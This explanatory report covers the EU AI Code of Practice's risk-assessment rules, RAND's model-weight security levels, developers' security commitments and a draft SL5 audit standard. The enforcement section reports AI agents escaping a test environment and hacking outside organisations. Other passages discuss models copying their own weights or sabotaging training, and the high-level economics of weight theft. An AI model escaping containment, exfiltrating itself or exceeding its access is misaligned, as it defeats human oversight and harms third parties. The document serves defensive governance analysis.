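A company that signs the Code mainly gains lighter supervision. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. It may also count those commitments in a provider's favour when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement all their commitments.

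A provider that does not sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore the reference point even for companies that do not sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety and security chapter may serve as a minimum standard of practice and influence what is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

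A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, but would then have to prove its compliance in the same way as a company that never signed.

### Who sets the bar at each step

Under the safety and security chapter, a provider first writes a framework that describes how it will manage systemic risks. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It then takes each model through the following steps.

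| Step | What the Code requires | Who sets the bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the risks | Cover four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation) and look for others | The Code for the named risks, the provider for any others |
| Test the model | Use at least state-of-the-art tests that match the skill of the relevant attackers | The research field, though the provider picks the tests |
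| Estimate the risk | Estimate probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" | The provider |
| Define risk tiers | Make them measurable, base them on capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached | The provider |
| Decide what is acceptable | Justify the criteria and apply a safety margin | The provider |
| Choose safeguards | Make them "appropriate", including sufficiently robust against attack | The provider, by comparison with its rivals and with research |
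| Report | Give the AI Office a detailed justification by the time of release | The Code for the contents and the deadline |

A risk tier serves the same purpose as a capability threshold in a developer's own framework. For each tier, the provider describes the safeguards a model at that level would need. The provider must also explain how using the tiers ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. But the Code gives no definition of acceptable risk against which to check this explanation.

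The safety margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for abilities the tests may have missed, and for attackers getting around the safeguards. The provider decides the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed. It has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This constrains the provider because it has to tell a regulator in advance the conditions under which it would refuse to release a model. The constraint would be stronger if someone other than the provider had a say in those conditions.

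The glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of such models accept as the best available method. The "state of the art" goes beyond best practice, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. Tests must reach at least the state of the art, so a provider cannot defend weak tests by showing that its rivals use them too. The rule for safeguards is looser. They must be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for their purpose, and a provider may achieve this through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Samwald and colleagues add in a recital that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art.

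The provider must normally use independent external evaluators as well as its own testers. It can do without the external evaluators if its model is no riskier than one it already treats as safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the safe model without having gone through the Code's assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

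The provider records the results in a Model Report. The report must contain every test result relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also state when the provider's justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the provider updates the report at least every six months unless little has changed. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with an interim version in the meantime. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

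### The invented developer under the Code

The invented developer's model can guide people with modest training through steps in making a biological weapon, so the company must define tiers for that risk. It could start from a template by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, which has example wording and placeholders to fill in. Suppose the company defines tier 1 as models that give no more help than a textbook, tier 2 as models that get such people past steps they could not otherwise complete, and tier 3 as models that guide them through the whole process. This model has reached tier 2. Under the company's framework, a tier 2 model is acceptable if its filters block at least 95 of 100 attempts. The company argues that few people would try, and that most would fail later for lack of equipment. Its filters blocked 98, so it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

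The need for a safety margin should make the company hesitate. Even if the 100 attempts were a fair sample of real attacks, a filter that stops only 94% of attacks in the long run, below the company's own pass mark of 95%, would score 98 or better about 6% of the time. A cautious company would run more tests or require a higher score. A less cautious one could write that three points above the pass mark is enough of a margin. The AI Office might object, but the Code gives no figure for the margin that it could cite.

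The company's own testers produced the score of 98, and the company would probably now need outside evaluators too. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an example of how long to keep a public call for evaluators open, and they consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The two periods add up to eight weeks, so a company that has not started looking for evaluators should not plan to release its model next month.

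Suppose the evaluators find a phrasing that gets past the filters 30 times in 100. The company would have to take this into account, and it would struggle to justify its earlier conclusion to the AI Office without fixing the filters. The Code also requires a description of each version of the model on the market, including differences in safeguards. If the cloud partner's copy ran without filters, the company would have to disclose this or file a false report. The Code takes a similar approach to protecting the weights, with a security goal that the provider defines.

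The Code would therefore give the AI Office much better evidence about whether the filters work and where they run. But the company would still have proposed the figure of 95, and the AI Office would receive the reasons for it at about the same time as the model's public release.

### Whether the Code is circular

Critics can fairly say that the Code measures a provider against criteria that the provider wrote. The second draft contained key performance indicators. LexisNexis reports that the drafters removed them from the third draft, of March 2025, and asked providers to define the criteria by which they would judge a risk acceptable. The final text keeps that approach. If a rival of the invented developer required its filters to block 995 of 1,000 attempts, it would have to hold back a model that the invented developer could release, and both companies could say that they had followed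 the Code.

Defenders of the Code can answer that the provider only proposes the criteria, which must also be appropriate. The Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A criterion that allowed an intolerable danger would not meet that requirement, even if the company applied it faithfully. The AI Office can then act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts the Office's powers, which include commissioning independent evaluations with access to source code, among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission can also require further safeguards, restrict a model or order its recall.

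This answer works legally because adherence to the Code is not conclusive, so a provider cannot settle the question by showing that it met its own criteria. EN 18286 also lets a company choose its own criteria, but complying with it creates a presumption of conformity for the quality system. In that respect the Code's weaker legal effect protects the public, because a presumption based on self-chosen criteria would be much harder to challenge.

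In practice, the AI Office can reject a criterion only if it has its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and neither the Act nor the Code supplies one. It also needs evidence, because under Article 93 it can require a provider to add safeguards against a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Future Society and other organisations wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

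The AI Office does have one advantage over any single company, because it receives the reports of all the signatories with such models. If four developers required filters to block 99% of attempts and a fifth accepted 95%, the Office could ask the fifth to explain the difference. A common bar could develop this way without a standard. The public would find the process hard to follow, because providers publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The bar would also depend on the companies' own choices, since if all five accepted 95%, comparing their reports would give the Office no difference to question.

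### How the Code came about

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting that autumn. The Office appointed 13 unpaid experts to write the Code. Those working on safety and security included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, whose study with Huw Roberts recommended leaving fast-moving topics to organisations more agile than the standards bodies. The experts consulted participants on three drafts, but they did not need a consensus and could adopt measures that most participants opposed. That is probably the main reason they finished in less than a year, while EN 18286 took 41 months. They still missed the legal deadline by about two months.

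Model providers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl published before the final text, found that providers attended workshops with the experts, while about 350 other organisations were excluded. Nearly half of the invited providers were American. The other organisations mostly took part in crowded online meetings, where they could not unmute and had to submit questions in advance. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

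The investigation also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic.

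Providers' special treatment has a legal basis. Under Article 56(3), providers are invited to participate in drawing up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Only providers have to comply, and only they can refuse to sign. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. But the power to refuse gave the companies leverage, because a voluntary code would have been nearly useless if the main developers had rejected it.

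In one case the investigators documented, Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. In the final text, discrimination is not one of the four named risks, but non-discrimination is among the examples that providers draw on when they look for further risks. This is stronger evidence of capture than anyone has published about JTC 21's standards, because both the request and the weaker wording are known. It is not proof, because the drafters may have reasoned that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, while much simpler software can discriminate too.

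The record on safeguards against weapons is more mixed. Biological weapons stayed on the compulsory list. A participant told the investigators that industry had pushed back against external evaluation, yet the final text requires it, with exceptions. Removing the performance indicators probably mattered more to whether the safeguards are adequate, but the investigators do not trace that change to any company.

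### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April. The 21 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight companies had dropped off the list since April, none of them a well-known model developer, and one had joined. The page does not explain the change.

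Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes the company's statement that it supports AI safety. xAI objected to other parts of the rules as harmful to innovation. It now has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, but signing only one chapter does not change how it must judge its safeguards.

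Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that go beyond the AI Act, according to the compliance website GPAI Safeguards. Meta had earlier called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek took no part in the process, according to GPAI Safeguards. Article 55 binds any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, whether or not it has signed.

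### What enforcement has shown since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish site TIC's en la Web.

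That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

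The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about these incidents, after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. In November the Commission asked for more information, including, according to Uuk, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

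Both companies had signed the Code but have still faced detailed questions. The Code gives the AI Office good grounds for asking them. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. It must also update its Model Report if an incident materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Commission can compare what the companies concluded before the incidents with what happened.

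But the public steps so far are requests for information. The Commission has not announced a decision that a signatory's safeguards were inadequate or that its acceptance criteria were too lax. Until it does, other providers can only guess how much risk it will tolerate. They would probably learn more from such a decision than from further guidance on procedure.

### Filling in the vague terms

The AI Office can make the Code more precise without rewriting it. It can issue guidance, and since February 2026 it has chaired a taskforce of signatories that aims to have them apply the Code coherently, as the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported.

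The most detailed example concerns Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, monitoring how the company manages them, and giving the board assurance that this is adequate. Under the Code itself, a company is presumed to fulfil the measure if, for example, a board committee oversees the risks and the executive who monitors them does not also run research or product development. The condition applies "as appropriate for the systemic risks", and the executives who manage the risks must be "suitable", so a provider might still be unsure whether its arrangements qualify.

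On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered an answer. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist. An auditor could check most of a company's answers to the checklist.

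The same method would be much harder to apply to the acceptance criteria in Commitment 4. For responsibilities, a regulator can draw on other industries' long experience of separating the people who take risks from those who check them. But those industries have no established figure for how many weapons requests an AI filter may let through, so a legal analysis of the word "acceptable" would not produce one. Unlike a good checklist for responsibilities, one for acceptance criteria would require the regulator to decide how much danger the public should bear.

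The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. It could use the review to add performance indicators or minimum pass marks for the four named risks. Signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the new text, and some might refuse a much stricter version. The Commission has announced no plan to turn the Code into a harmonised standard. If it requested one today, and CEN and CENELEC took as long as they did with EN 18286, the standard would gain legal effect in May 2030.

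## RAND's security levels for model weights

The Code of Practice lets a provider define its own security goal for its model's weights by naming the attackers it intends to keep out. RAND, an American research institute with no mandate to write standards, proposed a widely used scale for such goals in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

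RAND, a non-profit organisation, paid for the report with gifts from its supporters. Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, runs the AI security company Irregular. Two peer reviewers commented on the text, but no national bodies voted on it and there was no public enquiry. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the final report in 2024. A company that follows the report gains no legal advantage under the AI Act.

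### Why theft defeats the other safeguards

Training a frontier model takes data, expertise and a lot of computing power, and the weights contain the result. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs but still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

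The invented developer's misuse filters block 98 out of 100 attempts, but they run on the company's servers, so they block none on a stolen copy. A thief can also retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company cannot see what the thief asks, close the thief's account or get the weights back. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and arguably a second.

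Weights are easier to guard than most of an AI company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize the idea behind an architecture, but a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Copying one terabyte takes more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, but less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second. Some of the experts RAND consulted therefore favoured strict limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Others thought such limits would be ineffective and would seriously hinder legitimate use.

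### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the attacker's resources and skill. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it. A system at a given security level (SL) should withstand attackers up to the OC class with the same number, so an SL3 system should withstand attackers up to OC3. For each level, RAND also gives a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates are the minimum for reaching that level. The SL3 benchmark includes everything in the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2.

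| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what its benchmark adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication, prompt software updates, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, guarded data centres, mandatory external reviews |
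| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Use of the weights only through software that makes copying harder, a programme against insider threats, attacks by an elite outside test team, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, limits on output speed built into the hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
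| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that of top-secret material, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level that requires protection against a company's own employees. A company can therefore reach SL2 without it, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to get there.

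The definition of SL5 makes a weaker claim than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND gives no figure for "likely", which matters greatly when there are many attempts. If a company's defences have a 95% chance of stopping each serious attempt, and 20 groups each try once independently, the chance that at least one gets the weights is about 64%.

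### How RAND derived the measures

RAND first collected 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. It included methods when there was evidence that someone had used them in a real attack. It also included methods that most of the experts who commented on them thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

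Experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Measures against a method belong in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. If a method scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, a crime syndicate probably could not use it but an intelligence agency could, so measures against it first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods score 1 up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND then revised the lists in several rounds of consultation and added requirements that do not follow from any single score, such as the independent layers.

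RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked for frontier AI companies, so the companies that the scale would measure helped to design it, as they did with the AI Act's standards. But RAND published how many experts came from each kind of employer, which CEN and CENELEC have not done for their AI committee.

Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not mathematical averages. They are for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, so they show which attacks a poorly defended company should worry about, but not how often the same attacks would succeed against a company that had adopted the whole SL3 list. The claim that the SL3 measures stop SL3 attackers is based on expert judgement.

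The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore presents the benchmarks as information for security teams and writes that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Lahav's company, Irregular, also calls them preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

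RAND suspects that it underestimated the attackers, because states keep their best methods secret. The scores also date from 2024, and Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable. If an AI agent gave a lone hacker the skills of a crime syndicate, methods that scored 1 for OC2 would score higher, and the SL2 benchmark would list too few measures. A company that had followed the benchmark in 2024 could then truthfully say it still had every listed measure in place, even though those measures were no longer enough against its attackers.

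RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes another five levels. RAND calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", which fits the original one too, since the 2024 report says its levels do not imply how secure any particular model has to be. The levels help a company judge what its measures are likely to achieve, but someone else has to decide whether that is enough.

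### What developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared 12 developers' safety frameworks and found provisions on weight security in 11. Few of those 11 frameworks use RAND's numbered security levels.

Google uses RAND's levels most directly. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its framework in February 2025, and at the end of that year it still recommended SL2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, raises this to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes the change as a higher bar for misuse risks. The plus stands for additional measures, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, against insiders and well-resourced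 attackers other than states. RAND assigns these attackers to SL3, but Google does not promise SL3 for models with this capability.

Google's reason is that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and, unlike a crime syndicate, probably couldn't steal its weights. This assumes that the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person. A syndicate could sell the weights to someone who wants a weapon, and an angry employee could post them online. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, and the extra measures make more sense as a response to that danger than to theft by the weapon-makers themselves.

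Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research. It recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any of its teams improving AI, but says the whole field must adopt that level. Google can also proceed without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for another reason, such as matching the protection of similar models elsewhere. It has adopted the goals behind RAND's levels but not the benchmarks, so when Google writes "Security level 3", it means roughly which attackers it wants to stop, and it chooses the measures itself.

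Anthropic has changed its commitments more. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. It did not use a RAND number for its ASL-3 security standard, which covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. METR quotes the policy as requiring protection against attackers including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and internal employees, which is close to RAND's OC3, and also against state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

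Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from 24 February 2026, put recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had earlier promised to pause if it could not put the required mitigations in place in time. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind and safety might suffer. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of a mitigation this argument affects. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic still applies its ASL-3 protections to all its models and names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, keeps the separate section and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

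Anthropic's argument has some force. If one developer pays for SL4 while a rival protects an equally dangerous model only at SL2, a thief can steal the rival's model, and the first developer's spending does little to protect the public. Google gives nearly the same reason for its condition on SL4. But if every company waits for the others, none will start, so the argument supports a common legal minimum better than it supports waiting.

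The other large developers' frameworks, as METR quoted them in December 2025, differ widely in what they promise.

| Developer | When the stronger protection applies | What the framework promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | "High" capability | Groups of practices, such as access management and auditing, with no RAND level; controls for "Critical" capability still to come |
| Microsoft | High risk | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, with no RAND level |
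| xAI | No threshold given | Security already sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker |
| Meta | Critical risk | Access for a small number of experts, and protection as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| Amazon | A critical capability threshold | Measures against unauthorised access, illustrated by its current practices |
| Magic, a developer of coding models | Proficiency in a listed danger, such as cyber-attacks | Measures based on RAND's recommendations, against non-state and eventually state attackers, with no level number |
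| G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi | Rising capability | Four security levels of its own |

G42's level 2 should make theft highly unlikely even by state-sponsored groups, whereas RAND's SL2 covers only moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers. Because the two levels share a number, readers could easily mistake them for equivalents.

The frameworks mostly describe what companies intend to do, and there is little public information about the levels they have reached. xAI's statement comes closest in the table to claiming to have reached one, since a motivated non-state attacker falls roughly under OC3, but the quoted passage gives no evidence for it. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave her own estimate after saying that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said that AI companies sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company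 that did so would not meet the SL2 benchmark, which requires keeping weights off local devices.

### From benchmark to example in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice came close to making SL3 a minimum for every signatory. The second and third drafts named the level, but the final text of July 2025 does not. Those drafts were released on 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

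| Version | Attackers to withstand | Role of RAND's levels | Outside security reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second draft | Highly motivated, well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders | Measures "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", with SL4 or above encouraged against states | Frequent, by an accredited third party |
| Third draft | The same, with AI systems added as possible insiders | At least the SL3 goal "or equivalent", and at least the SL4 goal if the provider reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | An example of a suitable measure, where necessary |
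| Final text | Those the provider names, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others it expects | An example of guidance with which a provider can compare its measures | Regular, where the provider's own expertise is inadequate |

People had asked for more concrete measures, so the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* specified a level its drafters believed appropriate and said they expected comments on it. Some commenters evidently found the text too prescriptive, because the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives that as the reason for switching from RAND's benchmark to RAND's goal. An auditor could have checked the benchmark item by item, whereas under the goal the provider chooses its own measures and has to argue that they would stop a crime syndicate.

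The third draft also gave an example of how a provider might link a capability to a security level. The provider would have to meet the SL4 goal before any of its models could fully automate cyber-attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. According to the example, the measures needed to meet that goal do not yet exist. The drafters said they did not endorse the example's content, but if such a link had been binding, a developer approaching the threshold would have had to stop until someone invented those measures.

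The final text demands less than the third draft about which attackers providers must defend against. The third draft required protection against "well-resourced and motivated" attackers, while the final text refers only to "non-state external threats", a term that covers both a crime syndicate and a lone teenager. Providers must also defend against states only if they expect states to attack. Because a provider must take its models' capabilities into account and keep the risk of theft acceptable, the AI Office could object to a very modest security goal, but the text names no minimum that the Office could cite.

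The final text is firmer on security measures than the third draft, which gave most such measures only as examples. It lists specific measures, including a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, background checks and a limit on how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. A provider that departs from the list must achieve the same objective in another way and justify this to the AI Office. Several of the measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3 benchmark. One comes from SL4: confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield the weights while the model is running.

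The final text also requires providers to guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages another model's training, a threat that RAND did not design its levels for. Google likewise applies RAND's levels to this threat, while noting that the framework does not specifically address it.

In its Model Report, a provider must describe how far its security measures align with international standards or other relevant guidance, and the rules still name RAND's report as the example. The provider can therefore tell the Office that it meets SL3, but it does not have to.

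### The invented developer picks a level

Suppose the invented developer chooses SL3 as its security goal. It must then plan for attacks by its own employees as well as by outsiders. The AI Office can also see that the company has not promised to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

An auditor can then use the benchmark to look for discrepancies, for example that 90 people have access to the weights when the company's list shows 30. RAND sets no maximum. Some of its experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or unfeasible. The kind of access may matter more than the number of people who have it. Ninety people who can only send requests through a locked-down interface could be less dangerous than thirty who can copy the weights.

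The cloud partner is a bigger problem. RAND warns that a thief can avoid all the defences around the original weights by stealing a less secure copy. If the developer's own data centre meets SL3 but the partner's meets only SL1, an attacker will target the partner, so the weights are effectively protected only to SL1.

RAND's scale does not show whether SL3 was the right choice for a model that can help people make biological weapons. Google's framework would recommend level 2+ if the model reached its threshold for such help. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for protection against roughly the OC3 attackers for a similar ability. Someone who worried that a state might steal the model and then lose control of it could argue for SL4. Of the questions that decide the choice, only the likelihood of each kind of theft is mainly one for security experts. The others are how much harm would follow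 and how much the public should accept slower research and more expensive services to prevent theft.

The levels also don't cover misuse through normal access, which RAND excluded from the report. Its benchmarks include some checks on what users send to a model, such as the SL3 limit on queries per account, but these are meant to stop people from reconstructing the model from its answers. The two weapons requests in a hundred that get past the filters come from ordinary customers who have no access to the weights, so moving the model into an SL5 facility would not stop them.

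### A grade that a company gives itself

Any company can write "SL3" in its framework, because RAND does not inspect companies or award the levels. A company that adopts only the goals can also reject the benchmark as a test of whether it has met them. Some security details must stay secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim for themselves. A sceptic would say that the grade is mainly an impressive label, and that it might be worse than no grade if it reassures a regulator.

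A shared scale still makes the claims comparable. At the end of 2025, Google recommended SL2 for models that could help people with weapons. For broadly similar abilities, Anthropic and Microsoft named insiders and criminal groups as attackers to withstand, which corresponds to SL3. OpenAI listed practices without naming an attacker in the passages METR quoted. Without a common scale, an outsider would have had to compare four differently worded security descriptions and might well have missed the gap. The AI Office can now ask a provider at SL2 why its rivals consider SL3 necessary, just as it can compare the pass marks that providers set for their filters.

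A claim about attackers can also be shown to be false, unlike a promise of "robust security." If a disgruntled employee stole the weights of a company that had claimed SL3, the theft would show that something in the claim was wrong. But this works only if the theft becomes known. RAND reports that most advanced attackers stay undetected for years, and several of its national security experts said that the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state attacks. A year without a known theft is therefore weak evidence that a company meets SL3 and almost no evidence that it meets SL5.

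The comparison helps a regulator ask questions, but it cannot establish that any of the companies is telling the truth. To check a company's claims, someone outside it would have to test its defences against requirements more exact than RAND's lists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to set out such requirements for the highest level.

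## Turning the security levels into a standard that can be audited

RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for supervised access for everyone. A security team can work with that, but two auditors could disagree about whether one guard at a door counts as supervision. Outsiders can enforce a benchmark only if it comes with requirements precise enough for an auditor to pass or fail a company, a procedure for revising them, an authorised auditor, and a consequence for failing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026, provides much of the precision needed and an informal way of revising the requirements, but it leaves the audit to the company itself and sets no consequence for failing.

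### How the overlay works

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of these controls are requirements with blanks. For example, one requires two people to approve certain commands, and the organisation decides which commands. An overlay selects controls, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, but keeps NIST's wording. The SL5 overlay covers 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control and personnel security, and the company fills in any blanks it leaves open.

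The authors chose an overlay because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so they need to read only what is new. The table shows how the process applies to three of RAND's requirements.

| RAND's benchmark | What NIST leaves open | What the SL5 draft fills in | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised access for everyone (SL5) | Who may enter without an escort | Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances, with two such people present at all times | Door logs |
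| Protection equal to that of top-secret material (SL5) | Where to put entry lobbies with interlocking doors | Every entrance to and exit from the zones that hold protected information | The doors |
| A programme against insider threats (SL3) | How often to screen staff again | Every 18 months at the lowest clearance, every 13 months at the highest | Dates in personnel files |

Some of the technical requirements are just as exact. Racks that hold the most sensitive machines need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Links between sites need at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers.

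Other requirements still let the company set the important number. The draft's main defence against theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which works even if nobody notices the attack. If the weights take up two terabytes and the company wants copying them to take at least a year, it must cap the flow at about 63 kilobytes per second, which is still enough for roughly 10,000 words of text per second. A company that accepts one month could allow twelve times that rate. Both could comply, because the draft only requires theft to be infeasible within "acceptable time scales". It lists the choice of limits as an open question.

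The guidance on ten of the 43 controls is mostly an instruction to apply another NIST publication, on supply chains. The draft also requires companies to screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt their models, though it acknowledges that no available method reliably stops a sophisticated attacker. An auditor could confirm that a company screened its data, but poisoned data might still have got through.

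### Why it starts with buildings and chips

This first version covers only what companies must plan years ahead, such as rebuilding a data centre as a shielded enclosure or adding security features to a chip before its design goes to the factory. It leaves out changes a company can make in weeks, such as tightening its password rules. The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to.

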